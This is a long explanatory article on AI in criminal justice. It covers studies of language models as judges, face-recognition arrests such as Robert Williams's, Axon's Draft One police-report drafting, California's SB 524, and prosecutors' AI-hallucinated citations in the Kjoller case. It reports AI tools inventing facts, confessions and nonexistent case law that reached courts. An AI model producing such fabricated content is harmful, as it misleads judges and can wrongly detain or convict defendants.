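A low score isn't always a good sign. A model might get one because it reasons well for itself, or because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one and picks a winner for an irrelevant reason, such as which side came first. Suttle and Lillis found evidence of the second explanation in at least some models. The lowest score in the worst-case contests came from GPT-5-nano with its reasoning set to the minimum, a setup few people would trust to judge independently.

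The experiment also gave some advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If stronger advocates won only because they thought of better points, the summary should have helped weaker ones catch up, but for many of the judge models the gap between them hardly changed. Presentation may therefore matter as well as content, although weak advocates may also make poor use of a good summary.

Suttle told Legal Futures that it is undesirable for the advocate's quality to affect the outcome this much. He is probably right about a 90 per cent win rate. A rate of 60 per cent is harder to criticise, because the better argument arguably should win more often than not in a case that divided experienced judges. The experiment did not test human judges for comparison, and they might be just as easy to persuade. The cases were appeals on disputed points of law, although Legal Futures describes a contest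 between an AI prosecutor and an AI defence, so the results don't show how a model would weigh evidence in a criminal trial.

The practical danger is that an argument can reach the judge twice, in a brief and again in an AI-generated note. Suppose Marsh's judge has 20 minutes before the bail hearing, so she pastes both briefs into an AI assistant and asks for a neutral note on the main issues. The prosecutor's brief is better written, so the note presents detention as the stronger position. She allows for the fact that a prosecutor wrote the brief, but she makes no allowance for the note because she thinks of it as independent research. Marsh's lawyer can answer the brief but doesn't know the note exists.

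As a rough illustration, suppose that in 100 evenly balanced cases the assistant favours the better-written brief 65 times, when it would do so 50 times if writing made no difference. If the judge follows it in 40 per cent of cases and otherwise decides for herself, the quality of the writing changes about six results in 100 through the assistant alone (0.4 × 15). It would change none if she read the files first and used the assistant's note only to check for gaps. Suttle and Lillis asked their models for decisions, not summaries, so the figure of 65 could be quite different in practice. But Suttle told Legal Futures that a model that does research and case analysis is already shaping what the human judge decides, especially when she is short of time.

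### Do language models judge as people do?

The content of the advice matters as well as its source. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an earlier experiment on 31 US federal judges, with GPT-4o in place of the judges, using a simulated appeal over international war crimes. They varied whether the file described the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

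GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy. The human judges did the opposite, while law students in the earlier experiment had behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o act more like the judges, but none worked.

It isn't clear whether the judges or the model did better. If the appeal depended on a point of law, the defendant's likeable character was irrelevant, and the model was less biased than the judges. At sentencing, though, a defendant's character and history are often proper grounds for mercy, and a model that ignores them would give bad advice. The experiment used one case and a model that is now several generations old, so it doesn't establish that AI generally applies the law more strictly than people do.

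Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested other irrelevant influences on five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one invented case, an expert witness came from either Yale or Ohio State. Earlier research had found that this kind of difference in prestige changed how likely people rated a death sentence by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. It changed the models' ratings by at most 0.6 points. But the models were at least as prone as people to rate someone as more moral merely because she had been a victim.

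Individual answers varied widely. Ratings for a death sentence ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10, so a judge who asked the same question twice could get very different advice. The study is small, with ten valid answers per question, and its comparisons with people rely on other researchers' experiments. Its results are a reason to ask the same question several times, but they don't reliably measure how biased any model is.

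### Why consistency is not correctness

Large differences between judges are a serious fault in criminal sentencing, since the length of a prison term shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'.

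The study also claims that models can be more accurate than judges. Nobody knows the correct sentence for a fictional rape, so the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark. All the models came closer to that average than the judges typically did. The researchers argue that this puts the models closer to any plausible correct sentence.

A model can be closer than individual judges to their average sentence and still be further from the right one. Suppose five judges give sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years for the same offence. Their average is 6 years, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always answers 8 years differs from it by only 2, so it counts as more accurate. But if the right sentence is 4 years, the model is always wrong by 4 years, while the judges are wrong by 2.8 on average. The model is closer than the judges to the right sentence only if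 that sentence is near their average or on the model's side of it. If judges as a group punish an offence too harshly, a model that matches their average will also be too harsh.

Consistency has some value, because two people who did the same thing should get similar sentences. But the study measured agreement about identical cases. Judges also need to treat different cases differently, and a model could give the same sentence every time by missing the detail that sets one defendant apart.

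Using the same AI model can also lead many judges to make the same mistake. Lawyers can identify an unusually harsh judge by comparing her sentences with those of her colleagues in the county, and a defendant may be assigned to one of those colleagues instead. But if every judge starts from the same model's draft and the model recommends sentences that are two years too long, all the sentences will look alike and comparing them won't reveal the error.

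## How does reliance on AI change a criminal investigation?

Even judges who don't use AI themselves rely on case files put together by police and prosecutors, who now use it to find suspects, search recordings and draft reports. The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* describes US agencies using AI on body camera footage, jail calls and social media records, while state rules remain uneven.

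### What a face search returns

Face recognition software turns each photograph in a database into a set of numbers that describe the face, then ranks the photographs by how close their numbers are to those of the crime-scene still, called the probe image. There is always a closest match, even if the culprit's photograph isn't in the database.

Many systems drop candidates below a minimum similarity. Some strangers will still pass it:

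expected wrong candidates = photographs of other people × chance that a stranger passes the minimum

Suppose one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like the man in the pharmacy still to be mistaken for him. A search of a county's 200,000 booking photographs would then return about two wrong candidates, and a search of a state's 49 million photographs would return about 490. The rate is invented, and the real one depends a good deal on the quality of the still. But at any given rate, a larger database contains more convincing look-alikes, even though it is also more likely to include the right man.

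The detective who gets Daniel Marsh's name from such a list therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on his appearance, such as the stolen pills, a fingerprint on the back door or phone records that put him somewhere else. Another person's opinion that he resembles the man in the still adds little, because the software chose him for that resemblance.

### How a weak lead became an arrest in Detroit

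In October 2018, a man stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Five months later, an examiner at the Michigan State Police took a still from the shop's security video, showing a heavyset man in a baseball cap, and ran it against a database of about 49 million photographs. The results included an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in the suburb of Farmington Hills. According to his lawyers, it was only the ninth-closest match.

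The examiner sent Detroit police a report with Williams's name and photograph. It carried a warning in capital letters that it was an investigative lead, not a positive identification, and was not probable cause, the reasonable basis for suspicion that US police need for an arrest.

A detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up with five others and showed it to a loss-prevention contractor who worked for the shop. She picked Williams, but she had not been in the shop during the theft and knew the thief only from the security video. She was repeating the comparison that the software had already made, yet the police now appeared to have a witness as well as a computer match. According to Williams's later lawsuit, the application for an arrest warrant did not mention that she had never seen the thief in person, or that the still was of poor quality. The court issued the warrant.

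Officers arrested Williams in his driveway in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face and told them it was not him. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

Even a genuine eyewitness can add less than the file suggests. The value of an identification depends on how often the witness would have picked the same person if he were innocent:

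odds of guilt afterwards = odds before × (chance she picks him if guilty ÷ chance she picks him if innocent)

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the face search found the right man, and that a witness picks a guilty suspect from a line-up 80 per cent of the time. If she would pick an ordinary innocent suspect only 10 per cent of the time, her choice raises the probability of guilt to 77 per cent. But an innocent man found through a face search is in the line-up because he looks like the burglar. If she would pick him 60 per cent of the time, her choice raises the probability only to 36 per cent, although the file records a positive identification in both cases.

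Marsh's neighbour may remember something the camera missed, such as a limp, which would make her evidence worth more. But the detective showed her only one photograph, so she had nobody else to pick.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) helped Williams sue the city, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face search, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold the line-up. The city also agreed to train officers on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit cases since 2017 in which police used a face search to obtain a warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

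The line-up rule is probably the most useful term of the settlement. The lead report already carried a written warning, but it did not stop Detroit's detectives, because they could point to the witness as separate evidence. However, the settlement binds only Detroit. Elsewhere, the case file may show that a witness identified the suspect, but not how many candidates the search returned, where he ranked, or whether anyone edited the probe image before the search. A lawyer who knew that her client ranked ninth would ask what the police had done to investigate the eight candidates ranked above him.

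### What happens to evidence the tool does not flag?

Police also use AI after they have a suspect, to get through large amounts of evidence. In KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence*, published in October 2026, District Attorney Sim Gill gives the example of five officers whose cameras record nearly four hours of video during a 45-minute call. AI tools make searchable transcripts of such recordings and direct lawyers to moments that may be relevant. Gill says the lawyers then watch those moments. His office also uses AI for legal research, and he says prosecutors must read the sources themselves. The office does not use AI to write court motions or make substantive legal decisions.

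This is the office's own account of its practice, and it doesn't measure how much the tools miss. Gill's safeguard deals well with false alarms, since a lawyer who watches an irrelevant clip can discard it. But it doesn't help when the tool fails to flag a relevant moment, because nobody is directed to watch that footage.

Suppose the five cameras recorded 225 minutes of Marsh's arrest and the conversations around it, and the tool flags 20 of those minutes. In a minute it didn't flag, the neighbour tells an officer that the man she saw was taller than Marsh. She doesn't name Marsh or mention the pharmacy or the pills, and noise from a passing lorry garbles half the sentence in the transcript, so the prosecutor's search doesn't find it. US prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose important evidence that favours the defence, but they can hardly recognise it in a recording they haven't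 watched.

These tools should be compared with what prosecutors would do without them. Before they existed, a busy prosecutor with a small burglary case might have watched one officer's 45-minute recording and ignored the other four. A search of all five transcripts could well turn up more evidence in Marsh's favour. The danger is that the office comes to treat the search as a complete review.

Spot checks help only in part. If the prosecutor watches a random 60 of the 205 unflagged minutes, she has a 29 per cent chance of seeing the one that matters to Marsh. Across several hundred cases, such checks would show the office roughly how often its tool misses things, but they would leave most of the affected defendants unprotected. A second search based on the defence's theory might do more for Marsh. The prosecutor could look for descriptions that don't fit him, other people's names, and any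 mention of where he was that night. She can also give his lawyer all five recordings, not only the clips she found useful.

A search sends the lawyer back to the recording, but a summary is riskier because the lawyer may read it instead. Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evaluation*, expect UK police to use language models more, and the government is setting up a national centre for police AI. The possible uses they list include triaging intelligence and writing summaries that support charging decisions. Whoever decides whether to charge Marsh could miss something the summary left out, just as a judge relying on an AI summary could. A file with four video clips doesn't show whether the prosecutor watched everything or only those four.

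### How Draft One turns audio into a report

Axon, which makes Tasers and many of the body cameras US police wear, introduced Draft One in April 2024. The company claims that about 600 US police departments use the product and that it has contributed to some 600,000 reports, according to *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber.

In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) describe how the tool works. After an incident, the officer enters basic details, such as the type of crime and whether there was an arrest. Software transcribes the body camera audio. Axon then sends the transcript and these details, with its own instructions, to an OpenAI language model. The model returns a narrative that usually covers the background of the incident, what the officer did, how the suspect reacted, and the grounds for suspicion, in that order.

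The draft has bracketed gaps where the officer should add information. Axon also describes a feature that inserts deliberate errors for the officer to find. The officer edits the text, signs an acknowledgement, copies the text into the department's records system and closes the window. The draft then disappears, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group that investigated the product in 2025.

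Draft One doesn't use the video. If Marsh raises his hands and nobody mentions it, the model can't include it. Officers can compensate by describing events aloud, as the police in Adams and colleagues' study were trained to do. This can make the draft more complete, but an officer's spoken interpretation, such as "he's reaching for something", may then appear in the report as fact.

The model can also misinterpret speech. EFF gives the example of a person who says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show that they are listening. Suppose an officer tells Marsh, "So you were at the pharmacy that night," and Marsh answers "yeah, okay" while he looks for his keys. The report may describe his answer as a confession, though someone who watches the recording may think he was distracted.

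### Errors that look like facts

Axon has tried to limit how much its model makes up. One of its managers said the company turns down the model's "creativity dial" (Fortune, 2024). He was probably referring to temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words. Lowering it makes the text more predictable but does not check the text against what happened.

In Heber City, Utah, a body camera picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the AI-drafted police report said an officer had turned into a frog. The city's police described the error themselves, according to Unpublished's *RCMP quietly testing AI-drafted reports from body camera audio* (2026). Any officer who read the draft would have caught it.

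A plausible error is much more dangerous than an obvious one. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an Australian test in which Draft One produced a report about someone with a hidden firearm. The report included a claim that this person had previously threatened a woman's life, but according to the officer who reviewed the footage, she had said there were no threats. The officer caught the error while testing the tool on a past case, which is when people look hardest for mistakes. If the claim had reached a bail hearing in a signed report, a judge would have had good reason to give it great weight.

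A detective in Oklahoma City claimed that everything in an AI-generated report was heard on the recording. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of a bill on these reports, disputes this because a language model draws inferences as it writes. The committee had heard of a healthcare case in which a different AI tool combined two true facts, that a patient was HIV-positive and had mentioned pine needles in the yard, into a false statement that the patient was an intravenous drug user.

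The officer's review is supposed to catch such mistakes, but reading the draft may change what the officer remembers. Milne, in *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?*, explains that people reconstruct their memories and can absorb inaccurate details they encounter after an event. This research concerns witnesses, and it doesn't establish how often an AI draft alters an officer's memory. But officers are asked in Draft One's acknowledgement to confirm that the report matches their recollection, which is a weaker check if they read the draft first. A department could reduce the problem by having officers write a few sentences from memory before they open the draft.

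### Why EFF says nobody can audit the tool

EFF examined police records, department policies and Axon's manuals, and concluded that there is no meaningful way to audit the use of Draft One. The main reason is that Axon doesn't keep the drafts. If a signed report describes a threat that was never made, nobody can tell from the records whether the model invented it or the officer added it. Supervisors also can't tell whether officers correct the drafts or accept them unchanged.

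The logs that EFF found record when an officer requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed the settings, but nothing about the text. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the product's name. Axon had better information, and exported data from its own internal tracking when police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to answer a records request.

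An Axon product manager told a roundtable that the company discards the drafts "by design" because it did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Another Axon representative compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report.

The comparison is fair for changes that officers make to their own words, but an officer does not write the first draft that Draft One produces. If a colleague who had only listened to the recording wrote the first version of the arrest report, Marsh's lawyer would want to know which parts came from the colleague. A better argument for Axon's position is that storing the draft could be unfair, because a lawyer might use the software's error to attack the officer who corrected it. A court can deal with that by treating the draft as the software's output and not as the officer's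 earlier statement.

EFF's conclusion is also too broad. As long as the police keep the body camera recording, anyone with access can compare it with the final report and find out whether a claim is false. But they can't find out where the claim came from, and without knowing that, a department has little chance of learning which errors its officers tend to miss.

This matters when the officer has to defend the report in court. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, told a 2026 conference that agencies should be able to prove how they created a report, according to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*. He also warned that officers may check their first few drafts closely and then relax after dozens of good ones, which is a form of automation bias. In his example from Chicago, a federal judge questioned immigration agents'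 credibility after learning that at least one had used ChatGPT to prepare a use-of-force report. She had also found conflicts between official accounts and video. (An appeals court later vacated her injunction because the dispute had become moot, so the case set no rule about AI reports.)

### Do AI drafts save time?

Axon's publicity for Draft One, its AI report-writing tool, quoted an officer who said their agency had spent 82 per cent less time on reports. Adams and colleagues tested the claim in 2024 with a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, where 42 patrol officers used the tool and 43 wrote reports as usual. Across 755 reports, they found no significant difference in writing time.

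The researchers measured the time from when an officer opened a report until the officer submitted it, so a report left open during another call could count as hours of writing. The ranges in this table are rough 95 per cent intervals calculated from the trial's published estimates and standard errors.

| Reports included | Estimated change with Draft One, in minutes | Plausible range, in minutes |
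|---|---|---|
| All 755 | −30 | −107 to +48 |
| Without the longest 5% | +3 | −4 to +10 |
| Under four hours | +2 | −6 to +10 |
| Under one hour | 0 | −3 to +4 |

The first row is too uncertain to rule out a large saving or a large loss of time. The other rows make a saving of more than about six minutes per report unlikely, although leaving out long reports would understate the saving if the tool helped mainly with those. A separate analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant change. Axon claims that customers have saved about 300,000 hours over 600,000 reports, or half an hour each, according to DonanımHaber. That figure comes from customer surveys and is hard to reconcile with the Manchester results.

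Draft One may shorten the narrative but make little difference to the whole task. Adams and colleagues point out that officers must also enter data on every person they spoke to and every piece of property they collected, and that many already use templates for common offences.

Police departments report mixed results on whether AI saves time writing reports. In Fort Collins, Colorado, police found that reports took 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, according to KQED. That comparison was not randomised, so officers may have used the tool for simpler incidents. EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the tool after a three-month trial because checking the drafts used up much of the time they had hoped to save.

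Another tool did worse in a British test, in which Hertfordshire Constabulary used AI to turn recorded video interviews with domestic abuse victims into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the first version produced some hallucinations and that its statements were harder to read than officers' own. Adams, in comments that the ACLU published, puts the time the tool added at 18.5 minutes per incident. The developers were working on a second version, to which these results may not apply.

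### Are the reports any better?

In a later experiment, Adams and other researchers gave 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 police supervisors, who had an average of nearly 22 years' experience in approving reports. Officers had drafted 20 of the reports with Draft One, according to the ACLU. The supervisors did no better than a coin flip when asked to guess which ones.

Supervisors found no clear difference in overall quality, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy (p = 0.038). Adams describes the effect as a drop from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. The evidence is weaker than that drop suggests, because the researchers tested several aspects of quality, which makes one result of this size more likely to arise by chance. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to supervisors rather than how accurate it was. A stronger test would check the claims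 in each report against the video.

The ACLU takes some comfort from the ratings, because experienced managers did not seem to be fooled by polished prose. But although the managers rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as one would expect from a tool that can't use video, they approved about 22 per cent of the reports in both groups. A sergeant's doubts about a report help Marsh only if the sergeant sends it back.

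### Invented law and invented facts in other police documents

Police make similar mistakes with general chatbots. In Israel, police cited two legal clauses to oppose a man's request for the return of his phone. His lawyer told the court in Hadera that the clauses did not exist and that he suspected ChatGPT had produced them. The police representative withdrew the response and admitted that the citations were wrong, but insisted that whoever wrote the response had acted in good faith, according to Ynetnews' *Judge slams police for using fake ChatGPT legal citations in court case*.

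In England, West Midlands Police reportedly used Microsoft's Copilot, which generated false details about a past football match involving Maccabi Tel Aviv. According to *Police told to hit pause on AI-generated court statements*, a blog post by the training company VinciWorks, those details ended up in a police dossier that supported a ban on the club's supporters at a later match. The ban was a public order decision, not a prosecution, but an investigator could make the same error about a suspect's history.

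Reports from 2025 that South Korean police cited non-existent precedents when they closed a case need more caution. The Star's *AI ‘ghost cases’ haunt South Korean courtrooms* (2026) describes invented or irrelevant citations in filings at courts in Daegu and Ulsan, but lawyers wrote those filings, so they make the police reports plausible without confirming them. If the reports are true, the error is worrying because a closed case normally gets no hearing. In the Israeli case, an opposing lawyer looked up the clauses, but a victim who receives a letter closing the case may not have a lawyer to check it.

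### What California now requires

Some prosecutors refuse AI-assisted police reports. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept narratives produced with AI, according to EFF. California allows AI-assisted reports under conditions set by Senate Bill 524. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *SB 524*, a summary by the law firm AW Attorneys.

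The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 524* requires each agency to have a policy that any report written fully or partly with AI must disclose the use of AI and name every program used. An earlier version of the bill would have required the notice on every page, but the final version also allows it within the body of the report. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.

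The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage used to produce the report. Under the law, a draft is not an officer's statement, which addresses the concern about officers who correct the AI's mistakes.

The retained draft would be the most useful of these to Marsh's lawyer. If the draft and the signed report both describe a confession, she knows that the software produced the claim and the officer let it stand. If only the signed report describes one, the officer added it and can explain why. In either case, she can check the claim against the recording. From a disclosure notice alone, she would learn that AI was involved but not which sentences to check.

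The law leaves some gaps. An officer who generates several drafts only has to keep the first, and the audit trail doesn't have to record who made each later change. The definition covers software that writes reports from camera recordings or dictation, so an officer who types notes into a chatbot may not be covered. The law also sets no penalty for an agency that breaks the rules.

Police groups opposed the bill, which the public defenders' association sponsored. The association's director, Kate Chatfield, argued that police narratives too often become the "default truth" even when they contain errors, according to the Office of Senator Jesse Arreguín's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*.

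### Are California's police complying?

The evidence from 2026 shows agencies making choices about AI, but not whether their reports meet legal requirements. In December 2025, San Diego's police department told officers that it had authorised no AI tools for report writing, according to Police1's *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing*. By 31 July 2026, it was asking companies for information about such tools, at an estimated cost of $500,000 to $3 million. Los Angeles Times' *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (2026) reports that the department described this as exploration.

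Los Angeles has gone further, with a $235 million deal between its police department and Axon that includes a tool to draft summaries from body camera audio. When a police commissioner raised the risk of bias, the department's chief information officer replied that officers would have to review their reports before submitting them. SB 524 requires this review, among other things, but the reply doesn't show that the department will keep the first drafts.

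Axon's Draft One did not keep its drafts when EFF wrote about the signed law. EFF saw three ways to comply: Axon could change the product, officers could save the drafts themselves, or departments could stop using Draft One. Relying on officers seems the least dependable option, because an officer who forgets to save a draft before closing the window can't get it back.

Outsiders will struggle to find out which course departments have taken because, as EFF notes, California exempts police narrative reports from public disclosure. Researchers could ask departments for their policies and how many first drafts they hold. A department that reported 2,000 AI-assisted arrests but only 300 stored drafts would need to explain the difference.

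## Who answers when AI-assisted police or prosecution work is wrong?

A stored first draft can show that software invented a sentence in a police report, but not who should answer for it. The officer signed the report, a supervisor approved it, the chief bought the software and a company sold it, so each of them can blame someone else. Different people may also be responsible for explaining the mistake, correcting it and paying for it.

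### Does AI leave nobody responsible?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for the actions of a learning machine. On his account, we hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour to control it. An engineer who writes every rule meets that condition. But a machine that works out its own rules from data can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, so it would be unfair to blame either of them, and pointless to blame the machine.

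This argument doesn't apply to the PSA, because anyone can add up its points. It fits face recognition and language models better, but even there it depends on how specific a person's knowledge has to be. A prosecutor can't predict which precedent a chatbot will invent, but she can know that chatbots invent precedents, and she can look each one up. Similarly, we blame a driver with worn brakes even though he doesn't know at which junction he will fail to stop.

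The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different injustice in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish claims that when an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if that person had little control, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots received much of the blame, although automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at that altitude.

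In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that such a gap exists. He treats responsibility as a flexible practice in which we can ask people to explain themselves, criticise the attitudes their conduct reveals, or impose a penalty. A new technology doesn't make all of these impossible at once. A more practical version of the reply is that someone chose the tool, someone supervised the person using it and someone signed the result, and they controlled those decisions even if they didn't control the output.

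The reply is persuasive as moral philosophy, but it doesn't help a defendant much unless some institution finds out who those people were and what they did. A California bail case shows how hard it can be to find out.

### Kjoller v. Superior Court: the bail filing

Police arrested Kyle Kjoller in Nevada County, California, in April 2025. He faced several charges of illegal gun possession, and a judge ordered him held without bail, according to NewsNation's *California prosecutors used flawed AI in criminal case, report says*. Kjoller argued that the charges weren't serious enough under state law to keep him in jail until his trial. In August, the county public defender and the nonprofit Civil Rights Corps filed a habeas corpus petition asking a court to decide whether his detention was lawful.

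Deputy District Attorney Madison Maxwell filed the prosecution's answer in the state Court of Appeal on 4 September and verified its contents under penalty of perjury. *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order*, a brief by Kjoller's lawyers (Santina, White and colleagues, 2026), gives the most detailed account of the answer's errors. The brief is partisan, but it cites the court record throughout, and the district attorney's office has since conceded its central point. It lists three cases cited in the answer that don't exist. The volume and page numbers given for them lead to decisions about an arbitration clause, uninsured motorists, and whether a butter knife is a deadly weapon. The answer also misdescribed real cases and twice cited a section of the state constitution for a point it doesn't address.

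A week earlier, on 28 August, a judge had warned Lydia Stuart, the office's second-in-command, about AI hallucinations. The judge was hearing the case against another defendant, Kalen Turner, and told Stuart about invented citations in a different deputy's brief. Stuart later declared that the office immediately told its lawyers not to rely on AI and to check their old filings.

Santina and colleagues' dates for the four original briefs show how long the errors lasted after somebody noticed them. (Mental health diversion, which the prosecution opposed in two of the cases, lets a defendant receive treatment instead of going to trial.)

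| Defendant | What the prosecution opposed | Filed in 2025 | Who noticed the errors | Days until the office asked to withdraw the brief or fully corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | Excluding evidence | 8 August | Judge | 0 |
| McGrath | Mental health diversion | 13 August | Defence lawyers | 67 |
| Kjoller | Release before trial | 4 September | Defence lawyers | 163 |
| Mosley | Mental health diversion | 11 September | Defence lawyers | 64 |

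The office acted the same day when a judge noticed the problem, but took at least nine weeks when defence lawyers noticed it. Four briefs are too few to prove a pattern, but the difference is large. In November, Maxwell filed amended briefs for McGrath and Mosley that still contained some of the errors, bringing the number of briefs with errors to six.

### The first explanations and the refused sanctions

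On 23 September, Maxwell told the Court of Appeal that the "errored citations belong to real cases." Kjoller's lawyers list more explanations. They say Stuart and Maxwell phoned his trial lawyer, Thomas Angell, and told him first that the citations were to real lower-court decisions, and then that Maxwell had cited civil cases by mistake because she was researching too fast. Maxwell told another of Kjoller's lawyers that she had mixed up names and numbers from different browser tabs. At a hearing in the McGrath case, she explained two false quotations by saying that she had put quotation marks around words she meant to italicise.

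Some of this was possible, but the explanation about browser tabs can be true only if she had been reading about whether a scooter company's worker was an independent contractor.

Stuart also suggested to Angell that the motion for sanctions might itself be unethical. She later described this as a general remark that courts can penalise unfounded motions. But after the court refused sanctions, she emailed the defence a list of rules they might have broken and cautioned that similar motions might receive closer scrutiny. Although a prosecutor may fairly warn an opponent about a baseless accusation, this one turned out to be well founded, and the people she warned were finding most of the errors.

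The Court of Appeal issued a notice that it might, without further argument, grant Kjoller's petition challenging his detention. The lower court then reversed itself and held a new bail hearing. The appeal judges dismissed the petition as moot and denied sanctions, according to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court orders sanctions hearing about DA's alleged AI briefing* (2026). Civil Rights Corps describes this as the court agreeing that the detention was unlawful, which slightly overstates the notice, since the court never gave a full ruling on the detention. A court later convicted Kjoller of several firearms felonies.

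Kjoller was already in jail under a detention order when the false citations appeared. They were part of an attempt to keep him there, which seems to have failed. The case is therefore better evidence about how an office responds to an AI error than about how much such an error can harm a defendant.

The Court of Appeal denied sanctions twice without explanation, according to *California Courts Send Clear Message* (Toral, 2026). District Attorney Jesse Wilson admitted in November that AI had caused errors in one brief but attributed the others to human error, according to the ABA Journal. That month, his office appointed an AI policy coordinator and issued an AI policy. Stuart was still telling the court in the McGrath case that the allegations of AI use were unsupported.

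### The California Supreme Court steps in

On 14 January 2026, the California Supreme Court sent the case back to the Court of Appeal and required it to order the district attorney to show why the court should not impose sanctions. The Supreme Court did not find that anyone had used AI or misled a court. It left the same judges who had refused to look into the matter to decide whether to appoint a referee, who would hear evidence and make findings of fact. Toral, a lawyer writing for other lawyers, calls the order a turning point and sees the end of plausible deniability for AI mistakes, but the order is narrower than that.

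On 27 February, Wilson's office conceded that the filing in Kjoller's case had "all the markings" of AI errors and that briefs in four cases contained serious citation errors. Wilson wrote that his office had not been fully prepared for the risks of generative AI, according to Government Technology's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors*. He had taken one prosecutor off all casework and started using an AI tool from a legal research company. An audit of 18 months of briefs had found other citation errors, which the office considered minor and not caused by AI. The office argued that sanctions were unnecessary because it had already dealt with the problem.

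Santina and colleagues object that the office didn't explain how it conducted the audit, how many briefs it covered or which ones contained errors. They are right that nobody outside the office can assess the audit without this information. In November, the office had described the McGrath errors as "citation inaccuracies" rather than AI hallucinations. Maxwell had also told a judge that she copied one of the false citations from another brief without checking it, and by the end of March the office hadn't identified that brief. Either another faulty brief exists or her explanation was untrue, and the court needs to know which.

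The office also claimed that two prosecutors had filed the faulty briefs over about four weeks. The four original briefs were filed over nearly five weeks, or more than three months counting the amended briefs that repeated some of the errors.

### What the former prosecutor says

Maxwell gave a sworn declaration in August 2026 to support her argument that the court shouldn't sanction her. She had joined the office in July 2024, in her first job after law school. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (2026), she claims that Stuart urged prosecutors to use AI although the office had no policy or training on it, and that junior lawyers often worked with little or no oversight. She says she used generative AI to edit her briefs and didn't know it could insert cases that don't exist. She also claims that her supervisor refused to let her immediately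 report the mistakes and apologise.

In her declaration, she also says that her workload had grown after senior colleagues left and that poorly controlled diabetes had given her brain fog. She can't say for certain whether each error came from AI, her own drafting or her illness.

Maxwell has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, and she had repeatedly denied using AI. Her claim of ignorance is also easier to believe for the McGrath brief, which she filed on 13 August, than for the Kjoller answer. If the office warned its staff immediately after the Turner hearing, as Stuart declares, Maxwell should have known of the danger before she filed the Kjoller answer a week later.

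Other parts of Maxwell's account have some support. The office issued its AI policy on 10 November, after all four original briefs. Santina and colleagues say Stuart has acknowledged discussing the McGrath errors with Maxwell a week before the hearing. They also say the two then decided to do nothing. Stuart told the court in November that Maxwell had promptly informed her supervisors. None of this proves that Stuart stopped Maxwell from reporting the errors, but emails from the time might, and a referee could ask for them.

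Later in August, the Court of Appeal appointed a judge to investigate, the Los Angeles Times reports. Civil Rights Corps' page on the case, *Kjoller v. Superior Court of Nevada County*, says only that the court announced that it intended to appoint a referee. By mid-September, the district attorney was looking forward to working with "the court-appointed referee," according to CBS News' *Nevada County DA faces scrutiny after prosecutors allegedly used generative AI*. The county's Board of Supervisors had discussed the case behind closed doors. The referee had published no findings, and no court had sanctioned anyone over the briefs. Maxwell had resigned in May and gone to work for the district attorney in nearby Sutter County.

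### Who had control in Nevada County?

Matthias's argument fits this case poorly, because looking up three cases would have exposed the problem without anyone having to predict what a language model would write. It may never be clear which errors came from software, but a lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its citations wherever they came from.

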